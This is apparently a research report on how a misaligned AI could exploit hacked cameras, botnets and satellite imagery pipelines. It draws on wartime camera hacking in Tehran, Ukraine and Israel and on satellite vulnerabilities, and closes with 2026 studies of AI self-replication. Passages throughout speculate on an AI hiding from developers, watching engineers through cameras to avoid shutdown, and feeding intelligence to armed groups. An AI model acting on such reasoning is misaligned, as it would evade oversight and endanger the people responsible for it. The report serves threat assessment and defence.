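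This botnet, which security researchers call Raptor Train, included cameras and recorders, but its operators are known to have used them only as relays. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*, they sent their traffic through the devices to make hacking look like ordinary household internet use. Cameras may also have been a small part of the network. The FBI found that about 89% of the devices had x86 processors, which are common in PCs and larger network equipment, while most cameras use other chips.

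By April 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believed that most China-linked hacking groups were using networks of this kind. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), which the NCSC issued with 15 partner agencies, reports that hackers use these networks at every stage of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to stealing data. Reconnaissance here means probing computer networks, and the advisory doesn't mention anyone looking through the cameras. Another network, the KV Botnet, consisted mainly of outdated Cisco and Netgear routers. The hacking group Volt Typhoon used it while gaining footholds in critical infrastructure from which it could launch later attacks.

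Quiet use seems to have helped Raptor Train escape notice for longer than Mirai, which was reported within a month of its launch. Raptor Train had been running since mid-2021, but researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen did not identify it until July 2023, and American authorities did not disrupt it until September 2024. A misaligned AI system that wanted to watch people through cameras would have good reason to use them quietly too, because a flood of traffic would draw attention to them.

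### What has changed in ten years

Censys concludes that Mirai's method still works largely unchanged and that the main difference is the number of devices available. It has good evidence that the old weaknesses remain. For example, it found 117,000 home routers of one type whose setup login page was open to anyone on the internet. Censys suspects that many still have their factory settings, but a visible login page doesn't prove that.

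The claim about methods is less convincing. Mirai's original operators guessed passwords on devices that faced the internet directly. Aisuru's operators search for new flaws and reportedly hijacked an update server, while Kimwolf's operators reached devices inside home networks. The causes have changed much less. Manufacturers still sell insecure devices, owners still can't tell when something is wrong, and most of the harm falls on others.

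The number of compromised devices seems to have grown. Nokia estimates that botnets used about one million devices a day for attacks in mid-2025 and eight to nine million a year later, even though police broke up the Kimwolf botnet during that year. More than 20 smaller botnets now compete for the same devices. Nokia sells protection against such attacks and describes its figures as point-in-time estimates, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact increase.

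Outsiders also find it harder to count the devices at risk. According to Nokia's (2026) slides for a security conference, botnets up to 2024 used cameras, recorders and routers that a scan could find, while newer ones use TV boxes and phone apps that sit behind home routers. Nokia thinks that 100 to 200 million of these newer targets could be vulnerable. Censys scanned for devices that exposed Kimwolf's usual entry point directly to the internet. Its count fell by just over 500 after the police action and later recovered, but a change that small is little evidence about a botnet of two million devices.

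Some of the cameras that scans by Bitsight and other companies missed are therefore less safe than they seem. A home router that shielded a camera from Mirai in 2016 may protect it less now if a TV box or a visitor's phone is relaying strangers' traffic from inside the house. The devices known to have been attacked this way so far are mostly TV boxes, along with some digital photo frames, rather than cameras.

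## What have hacked cameras given states at war?

Since 2022, hackers working for or alongside Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran have reportedly used hacked cameras on enemy territory to follow convoys, find an air base, check where missiles landed and learn the habits of people they wanted to kill. The most detailed account concerns Tehran, where Israel is said to have watched through the city's traffic cameras for years before it killed Iran's supreme leader. Even there, the cameras were one part of a much larger intelligence effort.

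### Tehran

An Israeli air strike killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei at his compound near Pasteur Street on 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Two days later, the Financial Times described how Israel had prepared. According to The News' reprint of that report, *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), Israel had been able to access nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years, and their encrypted pictures went to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel.

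The most useful pictures were of Khamenei's staff. One camera happened to show where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms helped build files on the guards, with their addresses, working hours, routes to work and, most importantly, the officials they usually protected. Intelligence officers call such a record of someone's routines a "pattern of life".

Years of access can make up for a badly placed camera, because many pictures of the same parked car can be useful even though a single one is almost worthless. Suppose a camera catches a guard's car on only 30% of his working days. The chance that it misses the car ten working days in a row is about 3%, and over 250 working days it records the car about 75 times. That is enough to show when he usually arrives and which days are unusual. If he always protects the same official, his car is also a clue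 to where the official is.

The Financial Times called the cameras one of hundreds of streams of intelligence. Israel had also penetrated Iran's mobile phone networks. On the day of the strike, it disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers near Pasteur Street, so that anyone calling to warn the guards would have heard a busy signal. Data from the cameras and phone networks indicated that Khamenei's meeting was on schedule and senior officials were on their way.

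The CIA also had a human source, which the newspaper's informants considered more concrete than either of the other two sources. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the CIA learned Khamenei would be at the compound that Saturday morning. Israel and the United States had planned to attack on Friday night, but waited because of this information. The cameras therefore seem to have been used to map the guards' routines over several years and to help check, at the last moment, that the meeting was going ahead, while the information that set the date apparently came from the CIA.

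These claims all come from anonymous officials, and only two people vouched for the claim about nearly all the cameras. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* cites an Associated Press report in which two anonymous sources also said that hacked cameras had helped to plan the attack. The two news organisations may have spoken to the same people. Israeli officials might also exaggerate what they can see to frighten Iran's leaders, or credit cameras to draw attention away from informants.

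Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had been in the compound minutes before the explosion. In July, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, he admitted that the intelligence breach behind the killing was still open. His admission makes long-term Israeli access more believable, but the breach could be in the phone networks or among Iran's own officials.

### Ukraine and the roads into it

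The US National Security Agency and 20 other agencies, from 11 countries in all, issued the advisory *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025). It describes how a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, spied on organisations that deliver aid to Ukraine. The unit was also trying to get into cameras on a large scale as early as March 2022. The agencies think it "likely" used private cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations to track what was entering Ukraine. It also used public traffic cameras.

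In the agencies' sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit had targeted, Ukraine accounted for 81.0% of the attempts, Romania for 9.9%, Poland for 4.0%, Hungary for 2.8% and Slovakia for 1.7%. The last four all border Ukraine, which fits the idea that the unit wanted to see supply routes. The advisory does not give the number of successful attempts, which may have been small, since most of the CameraSwarm operator's password guesses failed. But a few cameras in the right places are enough to count trains.

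The same unit stole shipping records that listed senders, recipients, train numbers, routes and cargo. These records show what a train should be carrying, and a camera at the border can show whether the train arrived. The agencies don't say that the GRU matched the records with camera footage, but it had an obvious reason to collect both.

In January 2024, Ukraine's security service, the SSU, reported that Russia had also used hacked webcams to prepare and adjust missile strikes on Kyiv. By then, the SSU had blocked about 10,000 cameras since the full-scale invasion began. Jeong (2026), in *軍 헬기 위치까지 추적* (roughly, "Tracking even the positions of military helicopters"), gives a later figure of about 40,000 cameras that Ukraine had secured or cut off. The SSU's figure covers cameras that Russia could have used, so it is a better measure of how worried Ukraine was than of how successfully Russia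 used them.

Ukraine has struggled to solve the problem by banning cameras. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the country banned surveillance cameras in 2022, after a warning that Russia was using them to plan air strikes. Four years later, Antoniuk notes, government institutions and military units were still using Chinese-made surveillance equipment.

In October 2026, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, warned that intruders had gained access to video from Dahua cameras, changed settings and created their own accounts. CERT-UA did not say who the intruders were or when they broke in. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine* (2026) describes similarities with CameraSwarm and with a campaign in which a Russian-speaking operator compromised 58 devices. The warning is good evidence that cameras in Ukraine were still easy to break into in the fifth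 year of the war, but it doesn't establish that Russian intelligence was behind these cases.

In *Russian state actors are compromising IP cameras* (2026), the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD accuse at least one Russian service of systematically spying through cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries and Ukraine. The Dutch government summoned the Russian ambassador. Romanchenko's *The Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador over the hacking of CCTV cameras* reports that the hackers had reached only a small number of private cameras in the Netherlands, along routes that carry military cargo to Ukraine. The hackers seem to have chosen these cameras for their view of these routes.

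Ukraine's supporters have done the same to Russia. Fudzilla's *IoT proved security hole in Russian Ukraine war* summarises a Financial Times story about the head of a Ukrainian cybersecurity company who recruited dozens of hackers. They hacked into thousands of security and traffic cameras in Belarus and Russian-occupied Ukraine and wrote machine-learning software to separate military movements from ordinary traffic.

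The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a volunteer group called Team OneFist took control of a camera on a tall building in Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, in late 2022. By turning the camera and zooming in, the group watched Russian helicopters and ships and noticed a previously unknown air base. Ukrainian forces were then able to attack aircraft and air defences there.

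### Private cameras in Israel

The story of the Israeli poultry farmer comes from the same investigation, by Michaels and colleagues. His camera was one of more than 250 that hackers compromised in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru. Some were near strategic sites, main roads and areas where security forces operate. Israel's National Cyber Directorate confirmed the findings to another Israeli site, Walla.

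Summaries of the investigation disagree about who was responsible. Jeong attributes the break-ins to hackers linked to Iran and places them all in 2026. NEWSru reports that specialists suspect a hostile country but have not established which one. NEWSru's account is safer to rely on because it is more cautious, and it also gives exact dates. Jeong adds that the targets included number-plate readers, which would save an intruder the work of identifying cars from ordinary footage.

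The evidence of Iranian involvement in camera hacking is firmer for the 12-day war of June 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* reports that Yossi Karadi, the head of the directorate, later said Iran had used parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis for possible attacks. The Financial Times also reported that Iran hacked cameras in Jerusalem to see damage that Israeli censors had kept off the air.

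In the best-known incident from that war, Iranian hackers gained access to a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute, a research centre in Rehovot, shortly before an Iranian ballistic missile hit the institute. There is no evidence that the footage guided the missile. A street camera is more obviously useful after a strike, when it can show whether the missile hit. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, saw similar activity throughout the war and thinks it was probably meant to assess damage or correct the aim of later strikes.

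Hamas had used Israeli cameras earlier. Gaby Portnoy, a former head of the directorate, told Insurance Journal that hackers had got into thousands of public and private cameras over the years. He called the intelligence that Hamas gathered from private cameras near Gaza "a disaster", but didn't say how much Hamas relied on the cameras to plan the attack of 7 October 2023.

Iran seems to have gained much less from hacking Israel's cameras than Israel gained from hacking Tehran's. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Iran's hacks were of limited use because it couldn't process the continuous stream of images. That is plausible, but Iran may also have gained less because it had only a few hundred scattered cameras, while Israel had nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and control of the air. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of Israel's advantage came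 from better analysis rather than better access.

### When a protective network helps the attacker

Russia's leaders took the killing of Khamenei as a warning about their own cameras. The Financial Times' *New AI espionage powers trigger Putin camera scare*, published in June 2026, reports that the security services shut down parts of a camera system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, which is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch the people of Moscow. Engineers searched the system for internet connections and tried to seal it off before anyone switched it back on.

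This account also relies on anonymous sources. Two described the shutdown, and one of them also described the repairs. Putin's spokesman did not respond to the newspaper. But Alexander Bortnikov, the director of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, expressed the same fear publicly in May, when he said that "backdoors" in Tehran's video system had helped to locate the Iranian officials. His statement shows what Russia feared, but he may have known no more about Tehran than newspapers had reported.

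Guards install cameras at the entrances, car parks and approach roads that an attacker would most like to see, and keep them running all day. Better coverage therefore also helps anyone who hacks them. "All we have to do is find a way in," an official from an intelligence ally of the United States told the Financial Times about China's cameras.

Cameras can also expose the people who operate them. During protests in December 2025, Iran's government installed new cameras to monitor the crowds. Israel reportedly watched the video live and identified members of the Basij, a paramilitary force that the government uses against protesters. In March, many Basij members stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets at checkpoints, but Israel could still identify the checkpoints by combining traffic and dashboard cameras, car registrations and drone footage.

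Switching the cameras off would stop this, but it would also deprive the guards of the footage, which is presumably why Russia restored its system. Isolating the network is a compromise, but it is hard to do in a city with cameras of many ages and makes. One Ukrainian hacker told the Financial Times that cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin, "are still working and regularly hacked". He had an interest in saying so and declined to say whether Ukraine could analyse the footage on a large scale.

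Russia may have added to the risk from hacked cameras. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin has heightened security and limited travel amid coup fears* (2026) describes a leaked European intelligence report which alleges that the authorities put cameras in the homes of Putin's cooks, photographers and bodyguards. Staff who work close to him may not use internet-connected devices, which would deprive a spy of information. But unless the new cameras are well isolated, they could give an intruder the kind of detail about bodyguards that Israel reportedly had to piece together from traffic cameras in Tehran.

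For a single camera, a partial solution can be simple. The Israeli directorate helped the poultry farmer secure his webcam and turn it so that it no longer showed military activity. If someone breaks in again, they will see much less of interest.

### What an AI system would have, and what it would lack

The states in these cases had weapons, trained staff, years to prepare and many other sources of information. A misaligned AI system would lack some of these more than others.

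A misaligned AI system might need very few people to analyze footage from hacked cameras. Finding one person in surveillance footage used to require analysts to check each possible sighting by eye. The Financial Times reports that Israel has automated much of this work in recent years. Rotem Abeles, a co-founder of Airis, a company that sells such tools, told the newspaper that AI had cut similar work "from days to minutes" within a year. Abeles has a commercial interest in saying so, but Iran's reported trouble with its hacked feeds also suggests that analysis was a serious bottleneck. An AI system that can interpret video, as current models can to some extent, could do some of the analysis itself. It would still need computing power, which might be limited for a system hiding from its developers.

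Time could be a bigger problem. Israel could wait years for a pattern to emerge because its intelligence services outlast any single operation. An AI system might have to keep its access and its purpose while developers replaced it with newer models. Transferring and storing years of video would also give people many chances to notice the operation. Archived footage could shorten the wait; the Verkada intruders downloaded some within about a day. Some wartime uses, such as checking whether a missile had hit a building, did not require long observation.

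Other sources of intelligence matter because camera footage alone is rarely enough to explain an event. In Tehran, cameras could show officials' cars arriving, but the CIA's source apparently supplied the news of the meeting. Software might get some comparable information from hacked messages, social media or phone records, but recruiting a trusted person inside a guarded compound would be much harder. Lower-level help may be easier to buy, since Israeli prosecutors say that Iran paid Israeli citizens to map a politician's jogging route.

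Weapons are the clearest difference between a state and an AI system. Israel fired as many as 30 precision munitions at Khamenei's compound from jets that had been in the air for hours. An AI system could know where every bodyguard parked and still be unable to harm anyone without some way to act on that information. Team OneFist had no air force either, but its members passed what they saw to an army that already wanted to attack. An AI system might similarly give information to a government or armed group, although the recipients would have to trust a source they could not identify.

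A misaligned AI system could achieve some goals without force. If it wanted to avoid being shut down, it might benefit just from knowing that engineers had arrived at its data centre. One well-placed camera could be more useful for this than a city's network of traffic cameras, and the system would not need pilots, informants or years of records.

States with great advantages have also failed to find their targets. During the war in Gaza, Israel and its allies devoted vast resources to finding Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader behind the attack of October 2023. They even tried to pick out his long stride in crowds. Israeli soldiers killed him a year later in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed him just before he died, but he was not recognised because he was wearing goggles and a scarf wound tightly around his head.

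Khamenei did not live in hiding. One person told the Financial Times that Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either of his two bunkers, but he was in his office that morning. His guards drove to work and parked in their usual spots. Most people an AI system might try to follow, including the engineers responsible for it, live more like those guards than like Sinwar. They keep regular hours, pass the same cameras every day and have no particular reason to hide their faces.

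## How exposed are satellite imagery pipelines?

Satellites can photograph places that have no cameras, such as a remote road, a harbour or the back of a fenced industrial site. A misaligned AI system would rarely need to hack anything to get such pictures, because many satellite images are free and companies sell sharper ones. Researchers and governments have described weaknesses at most stages of the satellite imagery pipeline, but there is little public evidence that intruders have exploited them to obtain pictures.

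### Satellites that nobody can visit

An imaging satellite depends on firmware, the built-in software that runs its camera, steering and radio. In *Securing space tech* (2025), the World Economic Forum notes that operators can't reach a satellite to repair it, and that satellites were traditionally designed to last 10 to 20 years. Many therefore have old computers with little power to spare for encryption.

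In 2023, Willbold and colleagues examined the firmware of three satellites. According to *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025), they found flaws that could let an outsider get past identity checks, run unauthorised programs, change settings or extract data. They judged how usable some of these flaws were by studying the code rather than attacking a satellite in orbit. All three were small research satellites, so the study is good evidence that some satellite builders neglected basic protections, but weaker evidence about the companies that sell the sharpest images. An intruder would also need a way to send commands to the satellite, such as a suitable transmitter or control of a ground station.

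The best-known cases in which outsiders may have reached imaging satellites are almost 20 years old. In 2011, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described four incidents, relying mainly on an Air Force briefing. Landsat 7, an American satellite that monitors the land surface, suffered at least 12 minutes of interference in October 2007 and again in July 2008. Nobody discovered the first incident until after the second. Terra, a NASA satellite, suffered at least two minutes of interference in June 2008 and at least nine in October 2008. Both times, whoever was responsible completed every step needed to command Terra but sent no commands.

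The agencies that ran the satellites were more cautious. NASA confirmed two "suspicious events", and the US Geological Survey confirmed two "anomalous" ones. A draft of the commission's report suggested that the interference came through a ground station in Norway, but the station denied being hacked. The Register's *Inside the mysterious US satellite hacking case* (2011) reported that American commanders still did not know the cause more than three years later. The commission acknowledged that it had no specific evidence of who was responsible, and said it included the incidents because they resembled tactics in Chinese military writings.

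Laura Grego, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought there was very little evidence of Chinese hacking. In *Hacked Satellites?* (2011), she asked why China would attack Landsat, when its fairly coarse pictures were mostly free and China had helped to receive them through its own ground station. Her objection is convincing if the aim was to get pictures, but less so if someone was practising for an attack on a more sensitive satellite, where an intruder with access to the controls could forge data or destroy the spacecraft.

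### The radio link

Anyone under a satellite's radio beam can receive its signal, so only encryption keeps the contents private. For *Don’t Look Up* (2025), Zhang, Dai and colleagues used about $800 of equipment to listen to communications satellites from San Diego. They checked 411 transponders (relay channels) on 39 satellites, according to Malwarebytes' *Satellites leak voice calls, text messages and more*. Canberra Cyber Hub's *A Dish, $800, and All Our Data* (2025) reports that about half of the signals had no encryption. The researchers could access phone calls, text messages, data from power companies and information for tracking military equipment.

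The researchers did not report finding satellite images in the traffic they intercepted. They studied geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, so the researchers could aim a dish once and leave it. Most high-resolution imaging satellites fly far lower and cross the sky in minutes, so eavesdropping on them takes different equipment. Their operators may also use better encryption.

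The study is more useful as evidence of how a weakness can survive unnoticed. Aaron Schulman, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Satellites Are Leaking the World's Secrets* that operators had assumed nobody would check. The team spent nearly a year warning the affected organisations, most of which quickly began encrypting. Zhang and colleagues explain on the study's website that no single party is responsible for encrypting these links. Imaging companies can avoid this problem more easily if they control the satellite, the radio and the ground station. Some public weather and science satellites deliberately broadcast unencrypted pictures to help anyone who can receive them.

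People in the British space industry consider the radio link the most vulnerable part of a satellite system, according to CGI's *Threats to UK Space Capabilities*, a summary of work for the UK Space Agency. Much of their concern is about jamming, or drowning a signal in noise. Jamming could stop others from receiving a picture, but it would not give the jammer the picture.

### Ground stations, archives and accounts

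In the most famous attack on a satellite system, hackers broke into the ground network that managed Viasat's KA-SAT internet service and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe. The satellite was unharmed. The attack took place on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. It yielded no imagery, but it is strong evidence that an intruder can do great damage to a space service through its ground network alone.

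Official assessments from 2026 also focus heavily on ground systems. *Trends in Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications Systems* (2026), from Singapore's communications regulator IMDA, warns that attackers often target satellite operations indirectly, for example through internet-connected office systems or stolen login details. A joint report on low-orbit satellites by Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and American agencies warns that a successful attack could expose sensitive data and even cause physical harm (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) describes an official warning that hackers could alter mission data or steal files from a ground station's storage.

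Such warnings list what could happen but seldom estimate how often it does, and they tend to group communications and imaging satellites together. In *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes three scenarios for commercial satellites. One begins with someone deceiving staff, another with malicious code in the satellite's computer, and the third with a badly configured network. A year later, the agency still saw the space sector's security lagging behind its importance, according to Inside Privacy's *ENISA's NIS360 2026 Report*.

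Attacks on space organisations have been common but often crude. The Secure World Foundation (2026), an American research group, counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025, targeting 72 organisations. When the Finnish company ICEYE agreed to supply Ukraine with radar images, a pro-Russian group urged its followers to flood the company's website with traffic, but the address it gave them belonged to a European Space Agency (ESA) information portal. Even with the correct address, they could only have interrupted a service, not seen ICEYE's images. The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* also describes major breaches of ESA's computer systems. ESA gives away much of its imagery, so an intruder would gain little by copying that part of its archive.

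Many satellite operators now rent time on shared ground stations and process data on cloud servers. The UK government's *Cyber risks of cloud computing in the ground segment* notes that this arrangement is spreading rapidly. A specialist provider may have better security than a small satellite company could afford. But a break-in at one provider could affect many satellite operators, as the break-in at Verkada affected many camera owners.

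The last stage is the customer's account. An intruder with a customer's password could download whatever the customer had paid for and perhaps order new pictures. The order history could also be valuable, since it would show which places a customer such as an army or investor had been watching. Scans have counted open cameras, but there is no comparable public count of poorly protected imagery accounts.

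### Pictures that need no break-in

The European Union's two main Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can download the images, usually within a day. Each pixel covers a square of ground 10 metres wide, compared with about 30 centimetres in the sharpest widely sold commercial images. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 10 metres long covers an area equal to a quarter of one Sentinel-2 pixel, or about 280 of the commercial pixels.

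| Imagery | Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels covered by the truck | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 100 square metres | 0.25 | About every five days |
| Planet Labs' daily pictures | About 9 square metres | About 3 | About once a day |
| Sharpest commercial pictures | 0.09 square metres | Nearly 280 | Mostly when a customer orders |

In the Sentinel-2 picture, the truck takes up at most a quarter of any pixel, and the camera averages its brightness with the surrounding ground's. If the truck is twice as bright as the road, a pixel it fills by a quarter will be 25% brighter than its neighbours (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25). A viewer might notice a pale spot but could not tell a truck from a patch of new concrete. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the truck is about 8 pixels wide and 33 long, enough to see its shape and perhaps tell a tanker from a flatbed. This is still much too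 coarse to show a face or a number plate.

Free satellite images reveal more about large objects. A supertanker 330 metres long and 60 metres wide covers nearly 200 Sentinel-2 pixels. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Bloomberg and others used the Sentinel satellites during the 2026 Iran war to find tankers that were probably loading off Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and how Reuters identified a suspected oil spill nearby. An AI system could similarly follow the construction of a data centre without paying or breaking any rules, but the images would not show which engineers came to work.

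For moving targets, the timing of satellite passes is a bigger limitation than image sharpness. Suppose a truck stops at a site for three hours at some random time in a five-day period, and a satellite passes over once. The chance that the truck is there is 3 in 120, or 2.5%. If clouds hide the ground on half of all passes, the chance of photographing it falls to 1.25%. The traffic camera that repeatedly recorded a bodyguard's car in Tehran had a great advantage over a satellite because it could film the same place all day.

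If half the passes were cloudy, Sentinel-2 would produce a clear picture about every ten days, and a satellite that passes daily would produce one about every two days. Cloud cover often lasts for days, so the gaps could be much longer. Radar satellites can work at night and through cloud by sending out radio waves and measuring the echoes. The investigative group Bellingcat used free radar data from Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Radar pictures are harder to interpret, though, and the free ones are too coarse to identify a truck.

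A casual buyer can afford occasional high-resolution satellite images, but not constant monitoring. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. At $300 each, one image a day of a single site would cost about $110,000 a year. Journalists at *New Lines* kept costs down by using free data and buying from Airbus when they needed more detail. An AI system with some money and an account could do the same, provided the seller accepted it as a customer.

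### How governments and companies restrict access

Sellers can refuse a customer, delay pictures or remove a region from their catalogue. In the United States, commercial imaging companies also need a government licence with a "shutter control" provision, which lets the government order them to withhold pictures for national security reasons. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the government has never formally used this provision. In 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

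A supplier country can quickly withdraw access to satellite imagery. In 2025, when President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought from commercial companies. A year earlier, Ukraine had feared that Russia could exploit images of Ukrainian territory, so it signed an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the supply.

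The restrictions during the Iran war went further. On 6 March 2026, Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, announced a four-day hold on new pictures of the Gulf and nearby conflict zones. Within days, it had lengthened the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). In April, Planet began withholding pictures indefinitely, including those it had taken since 9 March, but released some case by case.

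In March, Planet and its competitor Vantor told The Spokesman-Review that no government had ordered the limits on their pictures. By April, Planet was telling customers that the US government had asked all providers to withhold pictures, while Vantor said that nobody had contacted it, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). Vantor was applying its own rules, which can limit who may order new pictures or buy old ones of places where American or allied forces are operating. A request may work almost as well as an order, because the US government is these companies' largest customer.

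In July, Planet reopened access to about 250,000 of the withheld images, as Kener (2026) reported in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (roughly, "250,000 images show the scale of destruction in Iran"). SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) also described this as a restoration of access, but it was apparently incomplete. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises a November New York Times opinion piece that called the restoration partial and found that limits had covered much of the region for most of the year. The affected areas included Gaza and Lebanon. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that they also included some places where American forces were not officially stationed.

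A delay can make a picture much less useful for attacking something that moves, because a truck photographed two weeks ago has probably gone. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and doubted that an indefinite block added much. A delay matters less for buildings, which stay where they are. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN, 2026) that older pictures still help investigators map terrain and infrastructure and work out where a photograph was taken. They would help an AI system in the same way.

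The restrictions probably did not keep satellite images from Iran. American officials suspected that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets, but as of May there was no evidence that its forces had used any from an American company. Iran had its own sources, and several news organisations reported that it received images from China and targeting data from Russia. The United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign competitors quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped showing.

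Investigators with fewer alternatives may have lost the most from the regional restrictions. Satellite pictures had helped journalists show that the United States was probably responsible for a strike on an Iranian school that killed about 175 people. Regional restrictions therefore have a serious drawback as a defence against a misaligned AI system. They reduce what everyone can see in a war zone, while a system seeking pictures of a data centre in Virginia or a port in Brazil could still buy them. A seller that detects a suspicious customer can act much more precisely by closing that customer's account.

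### False and altered pictures

A forger can also mislead people with satellite imagery without access to a satellite, by adding a crater to a genuine picture or removing a building from it, then publishing the result online. Many viewers trust satellite images because they can't visit the place themselves. In June 2026, the Israeli news site ynet described AI-manipulated satellite images, decoy targets and psychological campaigns in the war involving Israel, the United States and Iran.

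Changing the data before it reaches the archive would be harder but more dangerous, because the false picture would arrive through an official service. *SatBleed* (2026) cites *Firefly*, a 2023 study of how a forged radio signal could overpower the genuine one from an Earth-observation satellite, so that the receiving station would process false data as if it came from space. The study did not report an attack on a working news or military service.

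Independent satellites make such deception harder to sustain. A forger who adds a building to one Sentinel-2 picture would also have to add it to the next one and to pictures from every company that photographs the site. But a brief deception may be enough, since false evidence of a missile launch could influence a decision within minutes, long before another satellite passed over.

Iran published images of damage to American bases while recent American pictures were unavailable. The Washington Post carefully compared them with older Planet images and coarser European ones and concluded that they appeared genuine. Its reporters found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 military sites. They also found ten damaged structures that were missing from Iran's images, so a genuine set of pictures can still be incomplete. Another drawback of restricting access is that the reporters could not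 use more recent Planet pictures to check the damage more precisely.

### Protecting the pipeline

Encrypting the radio link can keep eavesdroppers from reading pictures. Combined with a check on the sender's identity, it can also stop a satellite or ground station from accepting forged messages, which matters more for satellites whose pictures are free. New satellites can have both protections from launch, but operators may be unable to add them to old ones. Britain has a voluntary, graded technical specification for ground stations, and the UK government's *Cyber resilience in space* mentions a review of government rules on the security of Earth-observation data.

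Account security is likely to give commercial sellers more protection for less money. Customers can log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. Sellers can limit how much each account downloads and look for unusual orders, such as a crop-insurance company requesting pictures of a military base. These steps would make a stolen account less useful to a human spy or an AI system.

Customer checks are meant to stop the wrong buyer from opening an account. A seller can verify who is paying, compare the name with sanctions lists and ask why a customer wants repeated pictures of a sensitive place. But many companies sell through resellers, and journalists cut off from Planet soon found alternatives in Germany, South Korea and Australia. Strict checks at one company would therefore do little unless others adopted them too. Customer checks also can't keep an AI system from using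 pictures that are free to everyone.

Digital signatures can help prove where an image came from. A computer on the satellite or at the ground station calculates a short code from the image file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one pixel makes the check fail. Ordinary processing, such as haze removal, also changes pixels, so each later step needs its own signature and a record of the file it started from. If signing begins only at the ground station, the station could still sign a fake image that arrived in a forged radio signal.

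Signatures are only useful if newsrooms, armies and the public check them and treat unsigned pictures with more suspicion. Signatures also can't expose a decoy. A signed photograph of a wooden aircraft on a runway is genuine, but an analyst still has to work out that the aircraft is wooden.

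## Can AI systems take over devices and spread between them today?

People directed Mirai, CameraSwarm and the wartime camera operations. In 2026, three research teams tested whether an AI model could break into machines and spread between them without a person guiding each step. They found that models can do this in the laboratory when the targets are poorly secured. The researchers had instructed the models to spread, so the experiments measure ability and don't show whether a model would try without being told to. The results also suggest that an AI system would have difficulty spreading through household devices, because the ones that are easiest to break into can barely run a capable model, and the computers that run one well are scarcer and usually better protected.

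### From separate tasks to a whole chain

An AI system replicates itself when it copies itself to another machine and runs there without human help. Most of the data it has to copy is its weights, the billions of numbers a model learns during training. It also has to get into the other machine, install software that can run the weights, and copy over its harness, the program that lets a model issue commands and keeps track of its work.

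In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that tested these abilities separately. The five leading models they tried succeeded at many of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which developed the tests, found that the models dealt well with companies that rent out computers but struggled to set up copies of a model and keep them running.

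The models were less reliable than their scores suggest. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but that score counts a task as solved if any of ten tries works. A model with a 7% chance of success on each try would pass about half the time.

Testing tasks separately gives stronger evidence that a model can't self-replicate than that it can. AISI explained that a model that can't do every task involved probably can't self-replicate, but one that can do each task may still fail to combine them.

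### Copying a model onto a weak server

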